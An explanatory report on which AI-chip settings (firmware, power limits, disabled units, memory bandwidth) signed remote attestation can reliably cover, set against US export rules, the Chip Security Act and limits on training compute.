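# Which AI chip settings are worth attesting for governance

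## How a chip signs claims about itself

An AI accelerator is a processor built for the arithmetic of machine learning. The best known are NVIDIA's graphics processing units (GPUs), which developers buy by the tens of thousands to train large AI models. Two accelerators of the same model can have different capabilities because much of their behaviour depends on settings. The manufacturer may have disabled some of one chip's compute units before shipping it. An administrator may have lowered the chip's power limit or divided it into isolated instances for different users. Its firmware, the low-level code that runs on the chip's own control processors, may be a version that restricts some feature.

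Remote attestation lets someone elsewhere learn a device's state without trusting its owner. The device signs a report about itself with a key that the owner cannot extract, and the recipient checks the signature. Cloud customers use this to confirm that a rented GPU is genuine and runs unmodified firmware before they send it confidential data. Red Hat (2026), a software company, describes the feature on NVIDIA's Hopper and Blackwell GPUs, with Rubin to follow, and counts the device owner among those who might have tampered with the firmware. Governments that restrict chip exports or sign agreements to limit training runs face the same problem, because owners may want to misreport what their chips are doing.

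### Who has proposed it, and for what

*Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), an early report on the idea from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, proposed putting a hardened security module on every high-performance data-centre AI chip. The module would block the chip from operating unless its firmware was valid and up to date, and that firmware could then offer remote attestation of "desired properties of the chip and the software it is running". CNAS wanted to use this first to enforce export controls, and later to check compliance with international agreements on large training runs. It guessed that leading firms could do the hardware security work in 18 months to four years, and warned that commercial versions of these features do not usually withstand a well-resourced attacker with physical access.

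In *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, a survey that grew out of a workshop, O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) focus more on the cluster. If an auditor does not know which chips took part in a training run, the developer can report only some of them. So they want verifiable evidence of how many accelerators a developer connected, and they also discuss capping the links between chips.

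*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) sorts 20 mechanisms by how ready they are. It classes remote attestation built on existing commercial features as near-term, while a version that could resist a state with physical access to the chip still needs research and development. None of the 20 is specifically attestation of a chip's configuration, which suggests that individual settings have had little attention so far.

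*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a written requirement. It is a preliminary draft of controls for protecting frontier models from the most capable state attackers. Under one control, accelerators would prove their "identity and configuration state" to remote parties, using measurements that the chip collects as it boots. The control does not list which settings count as configuration state. The draft is also written for a different situation from the one CNAS had in mind. A lab that follows SL5 runs the chips itself and wants an accurate report because its adversary is an intruder, whereas under export controls or a treaty, the chips' owner has a reason to want the report to be wrong.

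### One attestation, step by step

*RFC 9334*, an Internet Engineering Task Force architecture document by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, defines the usual vocabulary. An attester produces evidence about itself, a verifier appraises the evidence, and a relying party acts on the result. The accelerator is the attester. NVIDIA runs an online verifier, but customers can also run one locally. The relying party could be a cloud customer or, in principle, an export-control office.

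NVIDIA's GPUs exchange the messages in a format from DMTF's *Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM) Specification* (2025). DMTF is an industry association that writes standards for managing hardware, and SPDM is now an international standard too, as part of ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Security protocol and data model (SPDM) collection* (2026). One round goes like this:

1. The verifier picks a random number, or nonce, and sends it with a request for signed measurements. In SPDM the nonce is 32 bytes long. Nobody could have predicted it, so the owner cannot answer with a recording of an older and more flattering report.
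2. The request passes through the host, meaning the ordinary computer in which the accelerator sits. On an NVIDIA system the driver hands it to a control processor on the GPU. The host can delay or block the messages, but it cannot alter the answer without breaking the signature.
3. The chip assembles its measurements. Each one is either a raw value or a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if any bit of the input changes.
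4. The chip signs. The signature covers the log of the whole exchange, including the nonce and the earlier messages in which the two sides agreed on their algorithms. On NVIDIA's H100, a Hopper GPU, the trust in this step goes back to keys that the manufacturer fuses into the chip, as Ansari describes.
5. The verifier checks the manufacturer's certificate for the chip's key, makes sure that the manufacturer has not revoked it, and checks the signature and the nonce. Only then does it compare the measurements with reference values, the published values that approved firmware should produce. NVIDIA generates these with every build of its driver and of the VBIOS (the firmware in flash memory on the GPU board) and hosts them for verifiers to fetch.

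Attestation produces a set of readable claims. Those in NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* include a driver version such as 550.90.07, a VBIOS version, and a success or fail result for whether the measurements matched. Many relying parties will never look at the underlying hashes.

In the last step, Birkholz and colleagues allow a verifier to check either that a value equals an approved one or that it falls within a range. A range check would often suit a governance rule better, since a maximum wattage is a more natural rule than an exact one. But a range check needs the raw value, because a hash of the setting can only show whether it matches an approved value.

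### Measured, read out, or merely reported

A valid signature shows which chip produced a report and that nobody altered it in transit, but whether an entry is true depends on how it got into the report.

The most reliable facts are those the chip measures itself. Before a piece of firmware runs, code that is already running hashes it. Birkholz and colleagues describe a chain in which read-only code measures the bootloader and the bootloader measures the operating system kernel, so each layer is recorded before it gets control. An owner who swaps in different firmware changes the hash, and the new firmware cannot alter the recorded hash if the earlier layer signed it or stored it out of reach.

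A value that the chip reads out and signs is somewhat weaker evidence than a hash. Firmware looks up a number, such as its own version number or a debugging flag, and copies it into the report. That number is only as reliable as the firmware that copied it, so a verifier should check the firmware's hash before relying on the number. NVIDIA's network cards report both kinds of entry. *Networking Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* lists a 64-byte hash of the card's firmware and a raw one-byte security version number.

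Some values come only from the host, and the chip does not sign them. When a monitoring tool prints a clock speed, the figure has come through a driver and an operating system that the owner controls. In a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, a user reported that attestation still passed after they compiled and loaded a modified version of NVIDIA's kernel driver. The reply explained that the GPU signs measurements of its VBIOS, its fuses and the firmware that the driver loads onto it, and that NVIDIA's attestation does not check the kernel driver directly. An owner could therefore run a driver that displays any clock speed they choose, and the GPU would still pass attestation. The user concluded that anyone who cares about the driver has to verify it separately, through the attestation of the host's main processor.

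Even a signed entry is of limited use if nobody has published the value it should have. The network-card documentation includes a hash of the hardware configuration but no reference value for it. According to NVIDIA's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing*, the published set covers only measurements that affect the security of the device. A verifier could still record the hash on delivery and watch for changes, but the hash would not show what had changed or whether the original configuration was acceptable. Missing reference values are likely to be a general problem for governance uses, because a setting can greatly affect training speed without affecting whether anyone can steal data.

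Chips that support SPDM can differ in what they measure. The format has 254 numbered slots for measurements, and DMTF leaves the contents of 239 of them to the manufacturer. The standard measurement types include firmware, hardware configuration and firmware configuration, but none is specifically for clock speeds or power limits. The manufacturer therefore decides whether to include such a value and which slot to put it in.

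### Where a setting can live

How easily an owner can change a setting depends mostly on where it sits.

| Place | What it might hold | Who can change it | After a restart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuses | Chip identity, permanently disabled units | The manufacturer, once | Stays |
| Stored firmware and the flags kept with it | The VBIOS, the switch for confidential-computing mode | The manufacturer signs the code; the owner picks among signed versions and sets some flags | Stays |
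| Driver-loaded firmware | Code for the GPU's control processors | The manufacturer signs it; the owner picks the driver version that supplies it | Goes, until the driver loads it again |
| Volatile registers | Current clock speed | Firmware on the chip, and the host where the hardware and firmware permit | Returns to its default |
| Host software | Kernel driver, monitoring tools, start-up scripts | The owner | Stays on disk |
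| Equipment outside the chip | Switches, network cards, cables, cooling | The owner | Stays |

The last column can be misleading. A register loses its contents at every restart, but an owner can have a start-up script write the same value back each time, which makes the setting permanent in practice. An owner can also install new firmware that takes effect only at the next reset, so the stored and running versions differ until then. For this case, SPDM lets a verifier request either the current measurements or the pending ones.

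Registers are the hardest place to generalise about because access to them depends on the chip's mode. An H100 hides most of its control registers from the host in confidential-computing mode, but the host can reach far more of them when that mode is off.

Attesting to equipment outside the chip raises a different problem because no single component has information about all of it. O'Gara and colleagues note that a server's main processor can detect its own links and network ports but may have no information about the rest of the cluster, and that network cards and switches receive information only about the devices directly attached to them. Cluster-management software covers the whole cluster, but it is host software, and O'Gara and colleagues think it unclear whether anyone could rely on it for enforcement without leaving easy ways around it. Combining reports would partly solve the problem.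 Birkholz and colleagues describe a large router in which one main module collects signed evidence from all the others and forwards it with a description of the layout. A server full of accelerators and network cards could in principle do the same.

### Start-up state and run-time state

Suppose a GPU starts at nine o'clock, and its firmware reads the power limit, 500 watts, stores the figure and puts it in a signed report. At ten the administrator raises the limit to 700 watts. The report's signature is still valid, but the limit it gives is out of date.

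Asking again may not get a current value. If the chip answers later requests from the stored figure, a verifier who sends a new nonce at half past ten gets a freshly signed report that still lists 500 watts. Birkholz and colleagues state that a matching nonce shows the chip signed after the verifier sent the nonce, but the verifier can't tell how long before signing the value was recorded. They leave it to the signer to make sure that old values are still correct.

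A chip can close that gap by reading the register anew for each report. Changes made between reports are harder to catch. *On the TOCTOU Problem in Remote Attestation* (De Oliveira Nunes and Rattanavipanon, 2020) studies this problem in small embedded devices (TOCTOU stands for "time of check to time of use"). Its example is an electricity sensor that an operator checks once per billing cycle. An attacker changes the sensor's software to report false readings, then restores the approved software just before the check. Checking at unpredictable times does not solve the problem, because the attacker can watch the channel that carries the request, and the malicious software can erase itself when it detects the request.

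The same weakness applies to accelerators, where every request passes through the owner's host. NVIDIA recommends "performing regular attestations", which helps a customer catch a bad configuration before a workload starts. Regular attestation does much less against an owner who can briefly delay the request while restoring the approved setting.

A signed record of past changes helps. In De Oliveira Nunes and Rattanavipanon's design, a small piece of hardware uses a protected area to log the latest change to the device's program memory. The signed report covers that area, so the verifier learns when the memory last changed. They built this for microcontrollers with a few kilobytes of memory, and it tracks code rather than settings, so for a GPU it is little more than evidence that the principle works.

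SPDM already has something similar for debugging. Its flags can show whether a debug mode is active now, whether one has been active since the last reset, and whether an invasive one has been active at any time since the device left manufacturing mode. The format also supports a running hash, which a chip updates with each new event:

$$H_{\text{new}} = \text{hash}(H_{\text{old}} \,\|\, \text{data})$$

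Here the double bar means joining the two pieces end to end. If a chip updated such a hash every time its power limit changed, raising the limit and lowering it again would leave a different value than if the limit had never changed. But the hash resets to zero when the chip initialises it, so an owner could change the setting, use it, change it back and restart the chip to clear the hash. Catching that would require a record that survives restarts, as the longest-lasting debug flag does.

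### Four tests for a setting

Whether a setting is worth attesting comes down to relevance, coverage, binding and persistence.

A setting is relevant if it affects training capacity (the amount of training computation a set of chips can deliver in a given time) or the chip's legal status, for instance by changing the performance score used in US export rules. A GPU's video output configuration would affect neither, so there would be no reason to apply the other tests to it.

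A setting is covered if the signed report includes it, either directly as a value or indirectly through the chip's hash of firmware that contains the value. For example, a limit written into signed firmware code is covered indirectly, even if the report has no entry for it.

Binding requires a locked setting, meaning the owner cannot change it without visibly changing what the chip signs. The stored power limit in the nine o'clock example has coverage but not binding, because the owner raised the limit to 700 watts and the report still showed 500.

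Persistence concerns whether a setting stays the same between reports. If the chip read its power limit anew for every request, each report would show the current limit, which is enough for binding. But the owner could still run the chip at 700 watts all week and lower the limit to 500 whenever a request came in. A blown fuse avoids this problem because nobody can restore it.

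## What export rules and training capacity depend on

A setting is relevant if it changes a chip's legal status or how much training the chip can do. One often changes without the other. Connecting chips with a slow network reduces training speed but doesn't change their export classification. An operator may need a licence to lease the same chips to a new customer, even though nothing on the chips has changed.

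### Total processing performance and performance density

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the export rules. It lists advanced AI chips under Export Control Classification Number (ECCN) 3A090. The present criteria go back to the Bureau's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), which replaced a set from 2022 that BIS wanted to make easier to calculate. (The 2022 set included a threshold for interconnect bandwidth, and NVIDIA made the A800 and H800 to stay under it.)

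The main criterion is total processing performance, or TPP. The Bureau's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) reprints the whole entry, with this formula:

$$\text{TPP} = 2 \times \text{MacTOPS} \times \text{bit length of the operation}$$

MacTOPS is the number of multiply-accumulate computations per second, in trillions. A multiply-accumulate is D = A × B + C, the step that neural networks repeat most. The formula includes the 2 because manufacturers count that step as two operations, so 2 × MacTOPS usually matches the TOPS or FLOPS figure on the datasheet. BIS sums the result over all the processing units on the chip.

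NVIDIA's H200, a Hopper GPU, can do about 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, which gives a TPP of 1,979 × 8 = 15,832. It runs half as fast on 16-bit numbers, so the TPP is the same. TPP must be calculated from the rate for ordinary dense arithmetic. NVIDIA also advertises a rate twice as high, but it applies only to matrices with a regular pattern of zeros.

Performance density divides the score by the area of the silicon:

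$$\text{performance density} = \frac{\text{TPP}}{\text{applicable die area in mm}^2}$$

The applicable area includes only logic dies built with non-planar transistors. The H200's die is 814 square millimetres, which gives a density of about 19. BIS uses density as well as TPP because a limit on TPP alone would not cover small chips that together exceed it. For example, four chips with a TPP of 1,700 each total 6,800, while a single chip is controlled at 4,800 whatever its density.

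| Paragraph of 3A090 | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| a.1 | 4,800 or more | Any |
| a.2 | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| b.1 | 2,400 to just under 4,800 | 1.6 to just under 5.92 |
| b.2 | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to just under 5.92 |

A chip with a TPP under 4,800 falls outside all four paragraphs if its maker neither designed nor marketed it for data centres, but a chip's signed attestation cannot show how it was marketed.

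These thresholds still appear to hold in December 2026. BIS's January 2026 rule uses the same definition of TPP. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, lists the changes in the November rule, and none of them alters the numbers in the table.

If BIS counts only working compute units, disabling part of a chip could take it out of the entry. For example, a data-centre chip with a TPP of 6,000 and 800 square millimetres of logic falls under a.1. If the manufacturer permanently disables 60% of the compute units, TPP drops to 2,400 and density to 3, and the chip still meets b.1. If it disables slightly more, so that TPP is 2,360 and density is 2.95, the chip meets none of the entry's four criteria.

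### Theoretical peak or current configuration

The technical notes define MacTOPS as the "theoretical peak" rate, so TPP reflects the fastest the chip could run, not its current speed. An H200 still has a TPP of 15,832 if its owner halves the clock speed. It is less clear whether a clock cap that the owner cannot remove would lower the theoretical peak, and the answer depends on how permanent the cap is.

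Total processing performance, the measure used in the export rules, seems to exclude units that a fuse has permanently disabled, but not units disabled by a setting that the owner can reverse. The rules count "all processing units on the integrated circuit", which, read literally, might include permanently disabled ones. But NVIDIA disables some compute units on every H200 it sells, and the usual figure of 15,832 for that chip leaves them out.

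BIS also limits whose statements about a chip a factory can rely on. Under the 2025 text, a factory that makes advanced logic chips must presume that a chip falls under 3A090.a. One way to overcome the presumption is a datasheet "or other attestation" of TPP and performance density from an approved chip designer. Another is a statement from an approved packaging company that the chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors. The factory can't rely on the end user's word alone. Morrison Foerster report that the November rule narrows these options for designers that BIS has neither approved nor authorised.

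"Attestation" in that passage means a document from a company, not a chip's signature. Still, the passage suggests how a report signed by a chip could be useful. If the designer has already established each product's TPP, a verifier only needs to know which product it is checking and which units are enabled, and can look up the rest. A live clock speed reading would add little to the export classification.

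### The January 2026 rule for China

*Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) added a memory limit alongside TPP. BIS had reviewed licence applications for China and Macau under a presumption of denial, but it now reviews them case by case if the chip's TPP is below 21,000 and its total DRAM bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes per second (GB/s). The rule covers only exports from the United States, and the chip must already be on sale there.

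BIS gives two examples, NVIDIA's H200 and AMD's MI325X. The H200 is well under both the TPP and memory bandwidth limits, with a bandwidth of 4,800 GB/s. The MI325X has a TPP of about 20,900 and a memory bandwidth of 6,000 GB/s. Its TPP is so close to the limit that BIS likely set the limit with that chip in mind.

Total DRAM bandwidth is the combined data rate between the chip and its memory chips, whether those are in the same package (high-bandwidth memory, or HBM) or elsewhere on the board. Interconnect bandwidth is the two-way data rate over all the chip's inputs and outputs, excluding links to other chips in its own package. Memory traffic over an interconnect counts toward interconnect bandwidth, and all other memory traffic counts toward DRAM bandwidth, so a manufacturer can't leave some of its memory out of both figures. A manufacturer could still lower the DRAM figure by connecting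 memory through an interconnect, and the rule sets no limit on interconnect bandwidth.

BIS does at least want to know the figure. The applicant must state five specifications:

- TPP
- total DRAM bandwidth
- interconnect bandwidth
- the capacity of the DRAM in the chip's package
- peak power consumption at maximum TPP.

Only TPP and DRAM bandwidth have a ceiling. The definition of DRAM bandwidth lacks the words "theoretical peak", so it's debatable whether a chip with 7,000 GB/s memory would qualify if the manufacturer ran that memory at 6,400 GB/s.

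A manufacturer that tried this would have to disclose it, because applicants must explain any change to a model's specifications since its launch or earlier shipments. This requirement is the closest the export rules come to covering configuration. The power figure may be similarly useful. If the H200 needs a certain number of watts to reach its maximum TPP, one with a power limit far below that probably can't sustain the full rate.

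All of this describes the chip at the time of export. An independent US laboratory tests samples from each shipment before it leaves, but the applicant's certifications don't provide for measuring the same chips again later. BIS does say it will routinely confirm the accuracy of relevant parts of the certifications "using any methods it deems appropriate". Signed reports from the chips could be one such method, although the rule doesn't mention them.

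Most of the other conditions concern companies. The aggregate TPP of a product shipped to China and Macau may not exceed half of what US customers have received. The buyer must screen its own customers, and the applicant must list the intended remote users in China, Russia and six other places. This licensing route may also matter less than it did in January. Faisal (2026) reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that NVIDIA has stopped selling H200s under these licences.

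### The November 2026 rule for data centres

A Chinese company that couldn't buy an H200 could still rent one abroad. According to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), BIS concluded in 2009 and reaffirmed in 2014 that its regulations did not cover providing computing power over the cloud. BIS narrowed that exemption on 19 November 2026. In its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), BIS said the rule is meant to stop companies from getting around the existing restrictions through data centres in third countries.

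According to Morrison Foerster, an exporter now needs a licence to send covered chips anywhere in the world if it has "knowledge" that they will go into a data centre that provides significant computing power to a company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. "Significant" means more than 12,000,000 in aggregate TPP.

The regulations had already used aggregate TPP elsewhere. In the copy that CustomsMobile checked in August 2026, licence applicants had to calculate it by adding up the TPP of each chip. If BIS adds it up the same way here, the threshold in H200s is

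$$\frac{12{,}000{,}000}{15{,}832} \approx 757.96$$

The total is 11,984,824 with 757 chips, just under the threshold, and 12,000,656 with 758. Those 758 chips would fill about 95 eight-GPU servers, a small installation by industry standards.

Only chips that the affected companies can access count towards the 758. A data centre may hold 5,000 H200s and stay outside the rule if it gives those companies access to only 700 of them. Morrison Foerster therefore suggests that operators consider separating the computing that serves these customers from the rest.

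Very little of this is visible from inside a chip. Suppose a data centre in Malaysia has 2,000 H200s and rents them all to local firms. Later it leases 800 of them, with an aggregate TPP of about 12.7 million, to a company headquartered in Beijing. The control covers later changes of use like this one, even if the current holder took no part in the original sale, but each chip's signed report would be the same before and after the lease.

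Splitting the chips between two sites may not lower the operator's total, because BIS adds up "linked data centers" that share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. Whether two sites fit that description depends on networks and software outside any single GPU. Slowing the chips down wouldn't lower the total either if the count uses theoretical peak performance. A thousand H200s running at half speed would still have a total processing performance of 15.8 million.

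A chip can usefully attest its identity. If 758 different H200s sign reports from the part of a data centre that serves one Chinese customer, the operator can hardly claim to be under the threshold. But 700 valid reports are no evidence that there aren't another 58 chips in the next room. O'Gara and colleagues raised the same difficulty about auditing training runs. The figure of 758 may change, because BIS is taking comments on the rule until 19 January 2027, and Morrison Foerster single out the threshold and the aggregation method as points for industry to address.

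### The Chip Security Act

Congress has been working on a different problem, the diversion of chips to places where their exporters never had permission to send them. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites one estimate that more than 450,000 advanced AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025. NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged to the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December that smugglers are getting computers with NVIDIA chips into China (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*).

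Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* describes that version, which covered chips under entry 3A090 and computers under a related entry, 4A090. Each product would need a "chip security mechanism" before export, and exporters would have to report credible evidence of diversion, tampering or unauthorised use.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed its own version of the bill in March 2026. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the main passages. The Commerce Department would have a year from enactment to require a mechanism for reliably verifying "whether the product has been illegally diverted". The mechanism could be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure such as periodic audits at the buyer's site. An exporter could therefore comply without the chip signing anything, and a chip's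 clock speed or partitioning has no bearing on whether it has been diverted.

The bill is not yet law. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reports that lawmakers moved in July to put the bill and two other export-control measures into the annual defence bill. The other two would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and restrict chipmaking equipment. The Banking Committee's chair, Tim Scott, signalled support for the measures on 3 December, according to a Politico story quoted in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal describes Scott as the last lawmaker whose approval the measures needed. As of 4 December, Congress had not released the final text.

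Rehman, who claims no legal background, objects that the audits are only "periodic", because an owner who knows the date can move the evidence first. Similarly, an owner can restore an approved setting just before a request arrives. Surprise checks work much better against smuggling than against changed settings, because moving racks of servers takes hours or days, while software can restore a setting as soon as the request comes in.

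*Tracking AI Chips*, an October 2026 report, examines how well anyone can verify a chip's location. Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen wrote it for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University. Feldgoise told Tavenner that they compared physical inspections, mail-in inspections, video inspections, inventory software and geolocation. Only physical inspections and one form of geolocation, ping-based location verification, met all four criteria: verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable.

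Ping-based verification measures how long a signal takes to travel from the chip to a trusted server and back. Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a round trip of *t* milliseconds puts the chip within roughly

$$d = 100\,t \text{ kilometres}$$

of the server. Delays along the way can only make the chip seem farther off than it is. An owner can add delay but cannot make the signal faster, so a chip in Shenzhen can't pass for one next to a server in Frankfurt. The reply has to carry a signature from the chip itself, because otherwise any computer in Frankfurt could answer for it.

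CSET simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and physical inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than pings did. But Feldgoise says pings have serious limitations. CSET puts their accuracy at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is usually enough to identify the country, though perhaps not near a border such as the one between Singapore and Malaysia. It isn't enough to identify the building or the customer.

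The chip industry has opposed the bill. In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, says NVIDIA's representatives told him in technical discussions that they could track the chips, though they never put this in writing. His account comes from an MIT Technology Review article summarised in Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Was Feasible, MIT Technology Review Reports* (2026). NVIDIA did not respond to the magazine's request for comment.

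The claim of infeasibility has since become harder to maintain. On 30 November NVIDIA announced that it would require customers outside the United States that specialise in renting out GPUs to adopt its Fleet Intelligence software, which Faisal says can track processors for US government audits. NVIDIA gave no start date, according to Voltgrid News. It has also been unwilling to say whether the technology could prevent smuggling, and a determined owner may find even a feasible tool easy to evade.

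If the Act passes and Commerce chooses pings, the chip will need a key that the owner can't extract and firmware that responds accurately. For this purpose, the key and firmware are worth attesting, and the rest of the configuration matters only if it affects either one.

### How much training a set of chips can deliver

Limits on training raise a different question, because what matters for a training run is the total amount of computation. A simple product gives the training capacity of a set of chips:

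$$C = N \times R \times U \times T$$

*N* is the number of chips, and *R* is each chip's peak rate as currently configured, in operations per second. *U* is utilisation, the share of that peak used for useful training arithmetic. *T* is the time in seconds.

The 758 H200s can serve as an example again. Each peaks at about 9.9 × 10¹⁴ operations per second on 16-bit numbers. If they train for 90 days (7.8 million seconds) at 40% utilisation, then

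$$C = 758 \times (9.9 \times 10^{14}) \times 0.4 \times (7.8 \times 10^{6}) \approx 2.3 \times 10^{24}$$

operations, roughly seven times what OpenAI used to train GPT-3 in 2020. The 40% is realistic. Meta reported 38% to 43% for the largest Llama 3 model, which it trained in 2024 on up to 16,000 H100s.

For chips at full speed, dividing aggregate TPP by the bit length gives *N* × *R*, the number of chips times their peak rate in trillions of operations per second. The November rule in effect limits this product, and does not depend on utilisation or time. If the owner lowers the clock speed, *R* falls but the theoretical peak that BIS uses does not change, so a clock setting can be highly relevant to a training agreement but nearly irrelevant to export classification.

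Memory bandwidth doesn't appear in the formula because it acts through utilisation. A chip can only work on numbers that have arrived from memory, so the rate it actually reaches is at most

$$\min(R,\; B \times I)$$

where *B* is the memory bandwidth in bytes per second and *I* is the number of operations that the program does for each byte it moves. For an H200, dividing 9.9 × 10¹⁴ by 4.8 × 10¹² shows that a program must do about 206 operations per byte to keep the chip fully busy.

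Large matrix multiplications do this easily. Multiplying two square 16-bit matrices with *n* rows takes about 2*n*³ operations and moves at least 6*n*² bytes, or about *n*/3 operations per byte. With 6,000 rows that is 2,000, nearly ten times what the H200 needs, so somewhat slower memory would barely slow the multiplication. Adding two lists of numbers takes only one operation for every six bytes, so its speed depends entirely on memory speed.

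Generating text is closer to adding lists. To produce one token (a word or piece of a word) for a single user, a model reads all its weights and does about one operation per byte. Serving many users at once raises that figure, because the chip can reuse each weight it reads. Developers now train models partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model generates large amounts of text and learns from the results. A limit on memory bandwidth therefore restricts training more than the matrix arithmetic alone would suggest, by an amount that depends on the mix of work.

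Interconnect bandwidth also affects training capacity through utilisation, because chips that train one model together must keep exchanging results. Suppose each training step takes 8 seconds of arithmetic, followed by 2 seconds of waiting for data from other chips. If the links run at half speed, the wait becomes 4 seconds and the step takes 12 seconds instead of 10, so capacity falls by a sixth. The loss would be smaller, possibly zero, if the chips could do useful arithmetic during the exchange. Memory capacity affects this wait indirectly, because a model that doesn't fit in one chip's memory has to be spread over several, which usually means more traffic between them.

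Some settings are much better than others for proving compliance with a training limit. If a verifier knows the number of chips, *N*, and can rely on a signed cap on their peak rate, *R*, then *N* × *R* × *T* is the most arithmetic they can do in time *T*, however good the owner's software is. At 40% utilisation this limit would be two and a half times the true figure, but the owner would not have to reveal anything about how it trains its models. A cap on memory or link speed gives a much less certain limit, because engineers can recover part of the lost utilisation by rearranging the work so that the chips move less data.

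## Firmware versions and other facts that chips sign today

NVIDIA designed its GPUs' signed report for cloud customers, so the report deals mostly with firmware. It doesn't include a cap on the GPU's peak rate, which would be the most useful fact for a limit on training. The report's value for governance depends on how much else the firmware controls.

### What an NVIDIA GPU's report contains

NVIDIA's guide to its claims, now at version 3.0, lists 31 of them for each GPU. Of these, 22 concern the checking itself, such as whether the verifier could fetch the reference values or whether a certificate has expired. The other nine describe the GPU. Intel (2026), whose Trust Authority service can check NVIDIA GPUs together with the host's main processor, publishes sample claims for two Blackwell GPUs. The first has these values:

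| Claim | Sample value | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware model | GB100 | The silicon design |
| Unique identifier | A 48-digit number | The individual chip |
| Firmware manufacturer | 5703 | A code for the company |
| VBIOS version | 97.00.D9.00.35 | The firmware stored on the board |
| Driver version | 590.48.01 | The driver release in use |
| Secure boot | True | Whether the chip insists on signed firmware |
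| Debug status | Disabled | Whether debugging facilities are on |
| Match with reference values | Success | Whether the measurements are the approved ones |
| Switch-link identifiers | Not in the sample (optional) | The GPU's links to switch chips |

None of the 31 claims gives the clock speed, power limit, partitioning setting, number of working compute units, memory bandwidth or TPP. A verifier would have to infer the TPP from the hardware model, and "GB100" is less specific than a product name such as B200.

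The unique identifier is probably the most useful of the nine for the November 2026 rule. One request to Intel's service can cover up to eight GPUs, and the response includes a single pass or fail for the whole group. But a verifier would need the individual identifiers to establish that 758 chips are serving one customer, because the same eight GPUs could be used for many requests.

The guide is also out of date. It defines one check as confirming that the GPU's architecture is Ampere or Hopper, but two Blackwell GPUs pass that check in Intel's sample.

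### Sixty-four records without names

The claims summarise a longer report. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (*Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, 2026) extracted that report from an H100 by intercepting NVIDIA's software as it collected the evidence. They found 64 records, each with a hash of a component measured by the chip, and a separate block that identifies the driver and firmware versions. The verifier uses this block to find two files of reference values, one for the VBIOS and one for the driver release, and then compares the hashes. The files identify the hashes only by number, so an outsider can learn that record 9 matches without learning which component it covers.

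At least one record covers hardware. When a Hopper GPU has a faulty memory channel, NVIDIA can permanently disable the channel by blowing fuses, so the customer can keep the GPU. According to an NVIDIA advisory, repaired GPUs may then fail attestation under five driver releases in the 550 series, because the repair changes the measurements and those releases do not recognise the change as legitimate. So the chip measures something that depends on which memory channels work, although it does not appear in any claim.

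Release 550.127.05 fixed the problem, presumably by accepting the hashes of repaired GPUs as well. If so, a "success" now covers more than one hardware configuration, and the claim does not show which one is present. The raw hashes would still differ, but a verifier could use them to tell the configurations apart only if NVIDIA explained which hash belongs to which.

Adjustable settings are less likely to be among the hashes that verifiers compare. If the chip hashed its current power limit and NVIDIA published one approved value, a customer who lowered the limit to save electricity would fail attestation. However, NVIDIA's guide refers to "active" measurements in the reference files, which suggests that verifiers don't compare every record, and the records they skip could contain almost anything, including adjustable settings.

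Recovering a setting from its hash is easy only when the possible inputs are few enough to try. For example, if a record contained the hash of a single wattage in a known format, anyone could hash every whole number from 1 to 1,000 and see which one matches. This wouldn't work if the wattage were one entry in a long configuration file with an unpublished layout.

An experiment would be more informative. A researcher with administrator access to one GPU could take a report, change a single setting, take a second report and compare all 64 records. If a record changed, and it stayed the same across repeated reports when the setting was left alone, the attestation would cover that setting. If no record changed, the researcher would need to restart the GPU and repeat the comparison, since the chip may measure the setting only at start-up. If the records still didn't change, that would be fairly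 good evidence that the setting is outside the attested state.

Only NVIDIA could give a complete answer, and it has published little about how these parts work. Gu and colleagues could not establish which of the GPU's control processors produces the report. NVIDIA named one processor in a talk and a different one in its patents.

### Failed matches without tampering

Unnamed records are a particular problem when one fails to match its reference value. *Recurring firmware measurement mismatch at index 9 after VM reboot* (GitHub user lripoll96, 2026) describes such a case on an H100 rented from Google Cloud. On 19 February 2026 the virtual machine rebooted, and record 9 no longer matched. Attestation passed on 1 March after a full stop and a fresh start. The machine rebooted again the next day, and record 9 failed with the same wrong hash as in February.

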